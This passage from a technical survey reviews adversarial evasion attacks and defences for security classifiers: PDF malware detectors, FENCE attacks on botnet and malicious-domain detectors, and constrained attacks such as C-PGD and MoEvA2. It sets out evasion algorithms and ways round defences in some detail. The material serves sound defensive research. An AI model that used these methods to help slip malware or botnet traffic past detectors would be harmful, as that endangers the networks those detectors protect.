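MalGAN uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files withstood 0% of its attacks, while those trained with conserved features fixed withstood all of them. MalGAN produces feature vectors, not documents, but Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because an attacker could add the matching objects to a file.

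Mimicry makes a malicious file resemble a benign one, and a stronger version chooses the most benign-looking files to imitate. The stronger version mostly evaded the PDFRate-R detector trained on EvadeML's files but failed against those trained in feature space. A fifth, custom attack disguised the keywords that PDFRate's feature extractor looks for. Under this attack, a classifier built only on conserved features caught none of the files, and the PDFRate-R detector trained on EvadeML's files caught about 30%. PDFRate-B trained with conserved features fixed still caught 98%, so it had learned to use other evidence as well.

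Reverse mimicry inserts malicious code into a benign document. It defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files, and also evaded the conserved features in a fair number of cases, because the code was at paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Constraining the training attack can't help a detector with parts of the document that its features don't cover. Even so, Hidost trained with conserved features fixed was almost 20 points more robust than a classifier using only those features.

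Feature-space training protected against real attacks, and against a wider range of them than training on real altered files did. The comparison is slightly uneven because, to save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious files in each round, while their general procedure attacks every malicious training file. Some of the resulting classifier's fragility may come from having so few examples. The result is also limited because they chose test files whose malicious behaviour the sandbox detected reliably. About 14% of the malware in their test data used no JavaScript, and the conserved features may be the wrong ones for some of those files.

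### Proving robustness to insertions and deletions

A detector that withstands the attacks it was tested on may still fail against a new one. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that no attack of a given kind can succeed.

"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" introduces a new measure of distance between two PDFs, which is the number of subtrees directly below the root that differ. In the paper's data, there are 42 possible subtrees at this level, such as /Pages, /Metadata and /OpenAction. Adding a thousand pages from a benign document changes only /Pages, so the distance is one, even though the change can alter up to 1,195 of the 3,514 features. A limit on the number of altered features would have to be very high to allow this change, and would then allow almost any other change too.

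A robustness property is a statement that no change of a certain kind makes the classifier label a malicious file benign. Chen and colleagues define five:

- deletions within any one subtree
- insertions within any one subtree
- deletions within any two subtrees
- insertions within all subtrees but one
- insertions anywhere

These properties allow the attacker to delete the exploit itself, which Tong and colleagues forbid. As in the containment argument, the larger region still includes every real attack of the stated kind, so the guarantee holds. However, the classifier must flag more vectors that resemble benign files. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the distances small, and mention an earlier attempt at adversarial training on Contagio that raised the false-positive rate as high as 85%.

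Their training adds the loss on the unaltered file to the worst-case loss from the standard objective:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $S$ contains every change to the file that the property allows. An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, whereas verified training computes an upper bound. For example, if a unit in the network computes $3a - 2b$ and the attacker can set $a$ and $b$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the result must lie between $-2$ and 3. Passing such intervals through every layer gives a range for the final score, and training pushes the worst end of that range towards the correct label.

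Simple intervals become too wide to be useful. If two units both equal $a$, and $a$ varies over an interval of width 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic that treats the units separately gives a range from $-1$ to 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, giving tighter bounds.

Verified robust accuracy is the share of malicious test files for which the bound proves that no permitted change lets the file evade detection. If it is 99%, an attacker limited to permitted changes can succeed on at most 1% of those files, even with full knowledge of the network. The table shows verified robust accuracy for several classifiers. All values are percentages except training time.

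| Training | False positives | Minutes | Delete in one subtree | Insert in one | Delete in two | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.07 | under 1 | 90.3 | 0 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Adversarial retraining | 0.15 | 7 | 98.5 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78 | 1 | 7.7 | 99.0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Verified, changes in one subtree | 0.56 | 84 | 99.7 | 91.9 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Verified, also insertions anywhere | 1.89 | 84 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 89.0 |

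The monotonic classifier is a set of 100 small decision trees in which an added feature can only make a file look more malicious. Inserting features therefore cannot help an attacker evade it, but deleting them can. Verified training for one property can also weaken another. A network trained only on insertions in one subtree had a verified accuracy of 46.4% against deletions in one subtree, about half that of the standard network.

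A verified accuracy of zero means that the method did not prove robustness for any file, but some attacks may still fail. For insertions in one subtree, the adversarially retrained network still caught 84.6% of files under a gradient attack, so its true robustness is between 0 and 84.6%. For the first verified network, the range is 91.9% to almost 100%.

The verified networks are only slightly less accurate overall, at 99.74% for the first and 99.15% for the second, compared with 99.95% for standard training, but they raise many more false alarms. Among the 2,698 benign test files, the rates in the table correspond to 2 false alarms with standard training, 15 with the first verified network and 51 with the second. These counts are small, but at the same rates, a mail server that scans a million harmless PDFs would go from about 700 false alarms to 5,600 or 18,900.

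### Attackers outside the proved region

A real attacker can insert and delete in as many subtrees as the exploit allows. Chen and colleagues tested this with an unrestricted gradient attack, and their neural networks' average robust accuracy on the altered vectors was 0.6%. They then built documents from 495 of the vectors for each network. When they counted an evasion only if the document was still malicious, average robust accuracy rose to 94.3%, because the attack had often broken the exploit. This strongly supports Tong and colleagues' point that an attack on vectors needs some link to the malicious function.

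An improved version of EvadeML, which preserves the exploit, eventually got a working version of every test file past the first verified network. It needed as many as 43 edits to a file, compared with at most two for the standard network. The verified training made evasion harder, but an attacker with a few days of computing could still evade the network.

The second verified network resisted attack better. Chen and colleagues designed an attack against its properties, and after three weeks the attack had reduced robust accuracy to 44% and stopped making progress, although they think a better search could reduce it further. None of the five properties covers reverse mimicry, which changes benign files, because the properties describe only changes to malicious files. The first verified network detected none of 250 reverse mimicry files, and the second detected 50.8%.

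### Newer files and newer detectors

Chen et al. and Tong et al. both trained and tested their detectors on the Contagio dataset, whose files date from 2013 or earlier. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) rebuilt both detectors, trained them on Contagio and tested them on 45,000 files collected later, including bills, books and forms. Detection stayed at about 97% for both, but false positives rose from 1.9% to 25.3% for Chen et al.'s detector and from 5.0% to 12.6% for Tong et al.'s, which would make both unusable.

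Hardening isn't the only reason for the rise, since a new detector that Liu and colleagues built without adversarial training wrongly flagged 8.6% of the newer benign files. It translates each PDF object into something like assembly code, uses a language model to turn that into a vector, and classifies the graph of references between objects. Another version had 4.8% false positives, but it had the advantage of a language model already trained on the text of the newer files, without their labels. The rebuilt detectors may also differ from the originals, since Liu and colleagues say that experts chose the conserved features, although an algorithm found them.

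Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on training and kept weak features. Their best detector caught every reverse-mimicry file, with a false positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio. This is a weaker test than EvadeML because reverse mimicry doesn't adapt to the detector, and their other three attacks alter the graph rather than the document. They also point out that malformed PDFs can crash the software that extracts the features. A proof about feature vectors doesn't cover files whose features can't be extracted. Poppler, which Hidost relies on, failed on 632 files in their tests.

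Other recent detectors also change the features or the model. In *VAPD*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2025) train a network to reconstruct only benign PDFs and flag files it reconstructs badly. They report 99.54% accuracy and better robustness than earlier work, with 4.8% of the training resources. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis, replaces PDFRate-style keywords with statistics of the file's bytes.

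Later work has used other methods to prove robustness. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) cites CertRob, a PDF detector that uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and derives a guarantee from how large the majority is. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, which covers malware in general rather than PDFs, builds the guarantee into the model's architecture, as monotonic trees do, and reports only a limited loss of detection performance.

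## Botnet traffic and malicious domains with FENCE

Most of the PDF features recorded only whether something was present, whereas network detectors also use totals, averages and ratios that depend on one another. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) designed an attack for such features and used it against two neural networks. One detects computers infected with the Neris botnet, and the other detects malicious domains (the internet names of sites that malware contacts).

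The domain classifier uses records from the web proxies of a company with more than 100,000 computers. The data cover 227,033 domains, of which 1,730 are malicious. Each domain has 89 features that summarize all the connections to it. Chernikova and Oprea had only these features, not the underlying traffic. They judged that an attacker could change 31 of the features, such as the numbers of connections and bytes, and held the rest fixed. The attacker can add connections but can't delete or edit existing ones.

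### How FENCE builds a feasible example

FENCE groups features that depend on one another into families. The byte family contains the total bytes received from a domain, the total bytes sent to it, and the average, smallest and largest ratio of received to sent bytes per computer. Each family has a representative feature, which for bytes is the total received. Starting from a malicious example, the algorithm repeats these steps:

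1. It computes the gradient of the malicious score for every mutable feature and selects the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, it moves the family's representative in the direction that should lower the malicious score.
3. It recomputes the dependent features so that the family's rules hold again.
4. It measures the $L_2$ distance from the original example. If this exceeds the budget, it goes back and tries half the step.
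5. It removes the selected feature from the list of candidates, and stops if the classifier now labels the example benign.

A feature with no family takes an ordinary gradient step, followed by projection into the permitted ball.

In one altered example, the total bytes received rise from 32.32 to 43,653.50 and the total bytes sent from 2.00 to 2,702.62. Both grow about 1,351-fold, so the average ratio of bytes received to bytes sent stays at 16.15. If the attack had raised only the bytes received, the ratio would have risen to about 21,800.

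FENCE chooses the direction of each family's step using only the gradient of its representative feature. The recomputed features can then move the score in the wrong direction, as the repair in *ConAML* can. FENCE can therefore miss feasible evasions, and a better attack under the same constraints might succeed more often.

A feasible example can still be impractical to produce. In the example above, FENCE also raised the domain's registration age from 349 days to 3,616, so an attacker who registered a domain would have to wait almost nine more years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and say FENCE could treat the feature as immutable. The example is probably unusual, since the average increase over 45 other altered examples was just over one day.

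### Repair after the attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard gradient attack designed for images, looks for a small change that flips the label. It fooled the domain classifier 98% of the time, but with impossible vectors. In one case, a single computer had contacted the domain, so the total number of connections had to equal the average per computer, but the altered vector had a total of 233.56 and an average of 59.94.

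Chernikova and Oprea then repaired the finished examples. They kept the value of each family's representative and recomputed the dependent features with FENCE's rules. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier at an $L_2$ distance of 20, on 412 malicious domains that it had classified correctly.

| Attack | Labelled benign (%) |
|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3 |
| FENCE, also minimizing the size of the change | 79 |
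| Random choice of feature, gradient step | 91.7 |
| Random choice of feature, random step | 57 |
| Carlini–Wagner, constraints ignored | 98 |
| Carlini–Wagner, repaired afterwards | 0.5 |

Only 2 of the 412 repaired examples still evaded the classifier. In the example with one computer, the repair raises the average number of connections from 59.94 to 233.56, a change that was never tested against the classifier during the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack also changes almost every feature, so many features may need repair. Because it keeps the overall change small, its examples probably end up just past the decision boundary, where a slight alteration can restore the malicious label. FENCE changes about four features on average and computes new gradients after each repair, so later steps can compensate if a repair makes the example less evasive.

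The result applies to this way of repairing examples, not to every attack that enforces rules at the end. *CaFA* (2025) respects some constraints while it alters an example, then projects the altered example onto other rules it has extracted from the data. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2025) adds constraint handling to existing unconstrained attacks and reports better results than a specialized constrained attack.

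Choosing the feature with the largest gradient gave FENCE an advantage of only 6.6 points over an attack that chose features at random but still used the gradient for each step. The distance budget of 20 allows changes larger than almost any of the original vectors, since half the training vectors have a length below 4.52 and 95% have a length below 10.4. FENCE still succeeded 89% of the time at a distance of 5, which is better evidence that the undefended classifier was fragile.

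### Attacks on the botnet detectors

The botnet data come from CTU-13, a public collection of traffic from a Czech university network. Chernikova and Oprea used three recordings of the Neris botnet, training on two and testing on the third. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that classified individual connections scored 0.70. Another that classified one-minute summaries of a computer's traffic scored 0.97, but it was tested on a different recording.

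The summaries have 756 features describing traffic on 17 ports, the numbered channels that separate services such as web browsing and remote login. The attacker can change the 432 features that describe sent traffic. The features for each port form a family, with the number of packets sent as its representative. When FENCE adds connections on a port, it updates the total, smallest and largest values for packets, bytes and duration together. It also keeps packet sizes within the protocol's limit.

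FENCE evaded the detector of individual connections every time at a distance of 2. It evaded the detector that used traffic summaries 99% of the time at a distance of 16, though distances in the two feature spaces aren't comparable. The second detector's AUC was 0.98 without an attack, 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUC of 0.12 means the detector usually rated altered malicious traffic as less suspicious than benign traffic.

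At distances above 10, the successful attacks needed at most twelve new connections. The infected computer keeps all its existing traffic, so the malicious function should survive. This makes the examples more convincing than vectors made by editing a flow's statistics directly. However, the attack produces log entries, and Chernikova and Oprea report no test in which a computer sends the corresponding traffic. They also assume that the receiving server never replies. This is odd for TCP, which normally relies on acknowledgements, though the original data do contain such one-sided records.

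The FENCE paper calls the changes stealthy because they are small compared with the averages and standard deviations in the training data, but a few very large values inflate both. One added connection sent 112,404 bytes, which is less than the mean of 150,757 but more than twice the 95th percentile. The median connection sent only 415 bytes. The problem is worse for the malicious domains, where FENCE, at a distance of 20, added an average of 96,340 to the bytes received. That is more than the standard deviation of 84,148 and over 13 times the 95th percentile. A simple limit on traffic volume might catch many of these examples, although it would also flag some legitimate heavy use.

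### Class imbalance

The company's data contains about 130 benign domains for every malicious one. To see how this imbalance affects robustness, Chernikova and Oprea trained undefended models with 1, 5, 15, 25 and 50 benign domains per malicious domain. They attacked 62 malicious domains that all five models had classified correctly. Evasion at a given distance became easier as the imbalance grew, and at a distance of 20 the attack always succeeded against every model except the one trained on balanced data.

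The FENCE paper suggests that evasion became easier as the ratio of benign to malicious training examples rose because less accurate models are easier to attack, and because a model trained mostly on benign examples is biased towards the benign label. The bias seems the better explanation, since over most of the range evasion became easier while the classifier got better at ranking domains. Its AUC rose from 89% with balanced data to 93% at a ratio of 25, and fell to 83% only at 50.

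In the linear classifier, training on more benign examples can lower the constant $b$, which reduces the margin of every malicious example by the same amount but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. If this explains the result, a lower alarm threshold would restore some of the margin but cause more false alarms. Chernikova and Oprea didn't test this.

Imbalance also seems to help attackers who know the features but not the model. Examples built against the original network evaded a random forest 51.7% of the time with balanced training and 94.8% at a ratio of 50 to 1. They evaded a larger neural network 57.6% and 96% of the time, respectively. The trend is uneven between those ratios, since evasion of the random forest was 90.2% at 15 to 1 but 68.8% at 25 to 1. In the same experiment, the attack on the original network succeeded every time with balanced data and 93.3% of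 the time at 5 to 1. The evidence that imbalance harms robustness is therefore strongest at 50 to 1, where the model was also least accurate.

### Adversarial training on malicious domains

Chernikova and Oprea then trained the domain classifier on FENCE examples with a distance budget of 20. FENCE's success rate at that budget fell from 98.3% to 16.5%. The AUC was 89%, the same as the undefended network's in cross-validation, so by that measure the training did not visibly reduce clean performance.

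This is surprising for such a large budget. Three quarters of the training vectors have a length of at most 5.63, so any two of them are less than 11.3 apart. A ball of radius 20 around a typical malicious domain therefore contains many benign domains, which rules out robustness over the whole ball. The hardened network could resist the attack only because FENCE didn't reach most of the ball. The constraints may have excluded the conflicting regions, as the mask does for overlapping balls, which would be a strong argument for training with constraints. But FENCE may also have missed feasible evasions, in which case 16.5% understates how often an attacker could succeed. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

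Training took 11 epochs (passes through the training data) of about seven hours each, or roughly 77 hours in total, which is long for a network with hidden layers of 80 and 50 units. A balanced training set has 1,230 malicious domains and as many benign ones, so each epoch took about ten seconds per example. A company that retrained its detector often would need a faster implementation.

Chernikova and Oprea tested the hardened network only against FENCE, with the same objective as in training, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. A search without gradients, FENCE's second objective, examples transferred from other models or a more thorough constrained search might have found more evasions. They also didn't compare the results with training on unconstrained adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

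The defence was also tested on balanced data, an easier setting than a deployed detector would face, since the undefended models were more fragile when benign examples dominated. The AUC could stay at 89% even if detection got worse at low false-positive rates, where Hidost lost detections after unconstrained training. FENCE could also make the undefended network classify benign domains as malicious, with a 92% success rate, but no test covers such attacks on the hardened network. The manuscript for the journal version, *FENCE* (2022), applies adversarial training only to the domain classifier, so it provides no evidence on whether the same training would protect the botnet detectors.

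## Written constraints for botnet, malware and phishing data

FENCE relies on update procedures that Chernikova and Oprea wrote for particular groups of traffic features, so using it on phishing addresses would require new ones. Simonetto and colleagues separate the rules from the attack by having users write a domain's rules in a small formal language, which a program translates into quantities that a general-purpose attack can minimize. They tried this on botnet traffic, malware, phishing addresses and loan applications, and then used the altered examples to harden the classifiers.

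The botnet data are Chernikova and Oprea's one-minute summaries of CTU-13 traffic. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a later paper from Simonetto's group, counts 360 rules for the botnet features and 14 for the phishing data. The phishing data describe 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 63 features each. The loan classifier, which predicts whether a borrower will repay, isn't a security tool, but it is a useful contrast because seven of its ten rules are non-linear.

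### The constraint language

In this language, a rule $\omega$ either compares two numerical expressions $\psi$, using an operator such as $\le$ or $=$, or requires a feature to take a value from a list. An expression can be a constant, a feature $f$, the value $x_i$ that a feature had before the attack, or any combination of these using ordinary arithmetic. Rules can be joined with "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$).

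A rule can limit how a feature can change by including its original value $x_i$. In the botnet data, an attacker can add connections but not remove them, which is written as $f \ge x_i$. The limit of 1,500 bytes per packet is written as "bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets". The language has no symbol for "if", so conditional rules are written with "or". In the phishing data, for example, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. If $a$ is the number of occurrences of "http" and $b$ is the number of slashes, the rule is $(a \le 0) \vee (b > 0)$.

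An attack needs to know how badly an example breaks a rule, so the program turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the example satisfies it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give these translations, where $u$ and $v$ are any two expressions and $\tau$ is a tiny positive number:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $u = v$ | $\lvert u - v \rvert$ |
| $u \le v$ | $\max(0, u - v)$ |
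| $u < v$ | $\max(0, u - v + \tau)$ |
| A value from a list | Distance to the nearest value on the list |
| Two rules joined by "and" | Sum of their penalties |
| Two rules joined by "or" | Smaller of their penalties |

For example, the hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. If an altered vector has a hostname of 24 characters and an address of 20, the penalty is $\max(0, 24 - 20) = 4$. The penalty falls by one for each character the attack removes from the hostname or adds to the address. Once the hostname fits within the address, the penalty is zero and the rule stops influencing the attack.

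### C-PGD

C-PGD, or constrained projected gradient descent, subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD tries to raise. One step is

$$x^{k+1} = R\left(\Pi\left(x^k + \eta^k\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x \left[L(\theta, x^k, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x^k, \omega_i)\right]\right)\right).$$

The gradient therefore points towards vectors that the model misclassifies and that satisfy the constraints. With an $L_2$ budget, $\mathrm{sgn}$ means dividing the gradient by its length, so $\eta^k$ is the distance moved. Immutable features get a gradient of zero, and $\Pi$ brings the vector back within the budget.

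The function $R$ repairs the result. It rounds whole-number features back towards their original values, and when a rule has the form $f = \psi$, it recalculates $f$ from the other features. It can't repair inequalities. The group's papers are inconsistent about when the repair happens. The 2023 formula applies it after every step, but *Constrained Adaptive Attack* criticizes C-PGD for not checking the rules between steps.

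Rounding can break a constraint that a vector satisfied before. Suppose an attack on a phishing vector with no "http" and no slashes raises the count of "http" to 1 and the number of slashes to 0.2. The penalty is zero because any positive number of slashes satisfies the rule. The repair then rounds 0.2 down to 0, which makes the vector invalid.

In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications*, co-author Maxime Cordy says that C-PGD has limited success because many real constraints aren't differentiable. The botnet results in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* support this explanation. C-PGD found no valid evasion for any of five botnet-detection networks, while MoEvA2, the group's search attack, evaded one of them every time.

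C-PGD's results also vary widely between papers. In a 2023 paper, it lowered a phishing network's accuracy from 94.4% to 21.7%. In a 2024 paper, it lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network, with the same clean accuracy and attack budget, only to 92.8%. Both papers give the same step sizes, so the implementations probably differed. The published step sizes may explain the 2024 result. In a ten-step run, the first step covers a tenth of the budget and each later step is a tenth as long as the one before, so the attack uses only about 11% of its budget. A low success rate for C-PGD is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is robust.

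### MoEvA2

MoEvA2, the multi-objective evolutionary attack, is a genetic search. In each generation, it combines and randomly changes its current candidates to produce new ones, and keeps the best. It scores every candidate on three things:

- the probability that the model still gives the correct label
- the distance from the original input
- the total penalty for broken rules

MoEvA2 uses the algorithm R-NSGA-III, which compares candidates on all three objectives at once and keeps a range of compromises between them. A single score would need weights to set how much rule-breaking to accept in exchange for a lower probability. An attack succeeds if the model mislabels a candidate that satisfies every rule and lies within the budget.

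MoEvA2's search needs only the model's output probabilities, but it is slow. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that a gradient attack, the successor to C-PGD, was 75 times faster than MoEvA2. The paper's combined attack, CAA, therefore runs MoEvA2 only on inputs where the gradient attack has failed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still calls MoEvA2 the state of the art among search attacks on constrained tabular data.

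### Retraining on MoEvA2 examples

Simonetto and colleagues hardened the classifiers by retraining them on adversarial examples from MoEvA2, then attacked the retrained models with the same method. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Classifier | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet neural network | 100 | 0.8 |
| Malware random forest | 39.30 | 37.69 |
| Phishing random forest | 31.89 | 22.14 |
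| Credit-scoring neural network | 97.48 | 85.20 |

Retraining almost completely stopped the attack on the botnet-detection network. It prevented about a third of the previously successful attacks on the phishing forest but only 4% of those on the malware forest. The credit-scoring network remained easy to evade.

The test attack could change examples by up to four times the distance allowed in training, 4.0 versus 1.0 for the botnet data and 0.2 versus 0.05 for the other datasets. This makes the small improvements hard to interpret. The malware forest might have become robust up to 0.05 and then failed against larger changes, or retraining might have done little even at 0.05. An attack limited to the training budget would distinguish these explanations. For the botnet network, the larger attack budget makes the result more impressive, because the protection seems to extend well beyond the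 distance used in training.

The choice of model also matters for botnet detection. Without hardening, MoEvA2 evaded the neural network every time but a random forest on the same data only 5.41% of the time. A company that starts with the forest would already have most of the protection that retraining gave the network. However, a forest's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so small changes often have no effect. This gives a genetic search little guidance, and some of the forest's apparent robustness may disappear under a longer search.

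The altered examples in these tests are feasible but not necessarily realizable. Dyrmishi and colleagues later tested MoEvA2 hardening against real altered Windows files.

### How long the search runs

The 0.8% is convincing only if MoEvA2 searched long enough. Simonetto and colleagues found that its success rate on the botnet data rose from 12.92% to 100% with more generations, so a shorter search would have made evasion look rare.

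In their 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues varied the length of the search against both undefended and adversarially trained networks. The adversarial training used ordinary PGD examples that ignored the constraints, so the experiments test whether adversarial training still protects a network when the search is longer, but they don't directly test MoEvA2 retraining. The table gives robust accuracy for RLN, a type of network that adjusts how strongly training restrains each weight. The columns give the number of times MoEvA2 could query the model for each input.

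| Data | Training | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Standard | 96.4 | 94.0 | 1.0 |
| Botnet | Adversarial | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Phishing | Standard | 61.2 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| Phishing | Adversarial | 83.4 | 56.3 | 40.3 |
| Credit scoring | Standard | 1.7 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Credit scoring | Adversarial | 67.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

At 10,000 queries, the undefended botnet network looks nearly as robust as the hardened one. At 40,000, MoEvA2 evades the undefended network almost every time but almost never evades the hardened one. The training seems to have removed weaknesses that a longer search would have found, which makes the 0.8% for MoEvA2 retraining more plausible. But on the phishing data, the hardened network loses more than half its robust accuracy as the search gets longer, and it might lose more beyond 40,000 queries.

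The undefended credit-scoring network did slightly better against the longest search than against shorter ones. That shouldn't happen if the attack keeps every success it finds, so small differences between these figures may be due more to the search than to the model.

### Adding XOR features

Simonetto and colleagues also tried a defence that adds constraints instead of training examples. They gave the classifier new features computed from existing ones with XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two conditions is true and 0 otherwise. An altered vector is feasible only if each new feature matches the value computed from the existing ones.

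As an example with invented thresholds, let $e$ be 1 if a computer sent more than 10 packets on one port or more than 5 on another, but not both, and 0 otherwise. A computer that sent 12 packets on the first port and 3 on the second has $e = 1$. If the attacker raises the second count to 6, both conditions are true, so $e$ must become 0. A vector that still has $e = 1$ is invalid and gets a penalty of 1.

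Gradient attacks work poorly against such features. Raising the second count from 3 to 4 does not change $e$, so the gradient does not indicate that 6 packets will flip it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "shattered gradients" for defences that make a model's computation non-differentiable. According to TechTalks, the added features reduced the success of gradient attacks to nearly zero.

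MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, but the new rules make its search harder. It must change the second count and $e$ together, because changing only one leaves the vector invalid. If a packet count appears in ten XOR features, moving the count across its threshold can break ten rules. Even so, TechTalks reports that MoEvA2 regained its earlier success rate when it ran for ten times as many generations.

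Simonetto and colleagues consider the added features as effective as adversarial retraining. Together, the two defences lowered MoEvA2's success rate on the credit-scoring network from 97.48% to about 77% (the paper gives both 77.43% and 77.23%). Retraining alone lowered it to 85.20%.

With the XOR features added, MoEvA2's success rate against the botnet random forest rose from 5.41% to 6.63%. The test set contains roughly 400 botnet examples, so the difference is about five successful attacks and could be chance. It could also be real, because a forest that relies on $e$ gives the attacker another way to change its score. Pushing one packet count past a threshold also flips $e$. Either way, the defence did not measurably protect the random forest, which was the more robust of the two botnet models.

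### Fewer evasions or a slower search

Adding an XOR feature doesn't restrict what an attacker can do to real traffic or a real file. The detector computes the feature itself, so it is always consistent for any real object. If $h$ is the classifier and $g(x)$ the list of XOR features, the defended system is simply a new classifier

$$h'(x) = h(x, g(x))$$

of the original features. The attacker can still make every change to $x$ that was possible before. Each XOR feature adds one number to the vector, along with one rule that determines that number completely, so the set of possible objects stays the same size.

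The XOR rule limits only an attack program that treats $e$ as a separate variable, whereas fixing a feature that the attacker can't control, such as a server's reply, describes a limit on the attacker. Rules about ordinary derived features, such as mean packet size, are similar to the XOR rule. They stop an attack from using impossible vectors, but real traffic satisfies them automatically.

The new classifier could still be more robust, because training with XOR features may produce a different decision boundary. Retraining can have the same effect, and the botnet results suggest it sometimes does. But much of the evidence for XOR features suggests that they mainly slow the search for evasions. The search recovered its old success rate with ten times the generations, as one would expect if most of the evasions still existed.

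There is also some evidence that MoEvA2 is particularly bad at satisfying the kind of rule these features add. In the 2023 experiments on an undefended credit-scoring network, only 31.7% of its altered examples satisfied one equality rule and only 8.2% satisfied another. C-PGD's examples always satisfied both, because its repair function recalculates features that a rule defines by an equation. An XOR feature is defined this way, so a search that recalculated $e$ after each change would never produce an inconsistent vector.

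Slowing the search helps somewhat if the attacker must send every query to a monitored detector, which might notice or limit the traffic. It helps much less if the attacker has a copy of the model. In the 2023 experiments, MoEvA2 on its usual settings took less than two minutes to attack each of the botnet networks, so a search ten times slower would still take under twenty minutes.

### What an adaptive attack would have to test

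*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that researchers build after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it. Its new attacks at least partly circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference that year. Trying an adaptive attack isn't always enough, though. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to evaluate them adaptively.

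For XOR features, the most obvious way to adapt the attack is to change only the original features and recalculate the others before every query. This could make the attack much stronger. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a gradient attack left one credit-scoring network with a robust accuracy of 30.4% without repair between steps, and 6.3% with it. The adapted attack should also be run against the undefended classifier, with the same budget and number of queries. If its success rates on the two models were about the same, the defence would only have hindered the original search.

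An attacker can also adapt a gradient attack. If $p$ and $q$ are smooth approximations of the two conditions, each ranging from 0 to 1, then $p + q - 2pq$ equals XOR when $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, and has a usable gradient in between. The attack can use this approximation to choose its steps and the exact feature to check whether it has succeeded.

Success rates that stay well below the undefended model's under both attacks, and stop rising as the attacks run for longer, would suggest that the XOR features remove vulnerabilities. For the random forests, a solver like Zaro's may even be able to prove it. An XOR feature depends only on whether values exceed thresholds, as a tree's decisions do, so the solver could include it exactly and count the inputs for which an evasion still exists.

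## Constrained and unconstrained training examples compared

Chernikova and Oprea trained a network on FENCE's feasible examples but didn't check whether ordinary PGD examples would have protected it equally well. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran that comparison on botnet traffic and asked the same question about Windows malware. If PGD's infeasible examples protect a model well enough, a defender doesn't need to write constraints or build a sandbox.

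Each experiment pairs an attack treated as realistic with one or more attacks that take less computation. A copy of the classifier is hardened against each attack, using the same number of altered examples, and the realistic attack is then run on every copy. The setup assumes a defender who doesn't have the attacker's program or lacks the resources to run it thousands of times. In the text experiment, training on misspelled words raised a language model's robust accuracy on offensive tweets from 11.6% to 19.2%, while training on realistic synonym swaps raised it to 43.2%.

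"Realistic" means different things in the two security experiments. FENCE, the realistic attack on botnet detectors, produces feasible feature vectors rather than traffic, although Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that these vectors can always be converted back into raw traffic data. AIMED, the realistic attack on malware detectors, produces Windows programs that still run, so its examples are realizable. To check the examples, Dyrmishi and colleagues applied the written constraints of Simonetto and colleagues to every attack's output. All of FENCE's and AIMED's examples satisfied them, and none of PGD's did.

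### The cost of an example

The table gives the average time each attack needed to produce one altered example.

| Data | Attack | Seconds | Relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 1,500 malware examples take 3 seconds with PGD, 15 hours with MoEvA2 and almost 19 hours with AIMED. Although MoEvA2 works only on feature vectors, it takes just a fifth less time than AIMED, and someone still has to write the constraints. It would have to protect the classifier almost as well as AIMED to be worth running. On botnet traffic, the constrained attack is only about eight times slower than PGD, so a faster method would save much less time.

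### Botnet detectors

The botnet experiment uses three botnets from CTU-13: Neris, Rbot and Virut. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the network from the FENCE paper for ten epochs on each, generating new altered examples during training. PGD and FENCE both had an $L_2$ budget of 12 and five steps per example. The test attack was FENCE with 100 steps.

They also changed PGD to stop as soon as the network mislabelled the example. Stopping early produces examples just past the decision boundary, and training on them usually does less harm to clean accuracy.

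| Botnet | Training | Clean AUC (%) | Robust accuracy against FENCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Standard | 97.54 | 0 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
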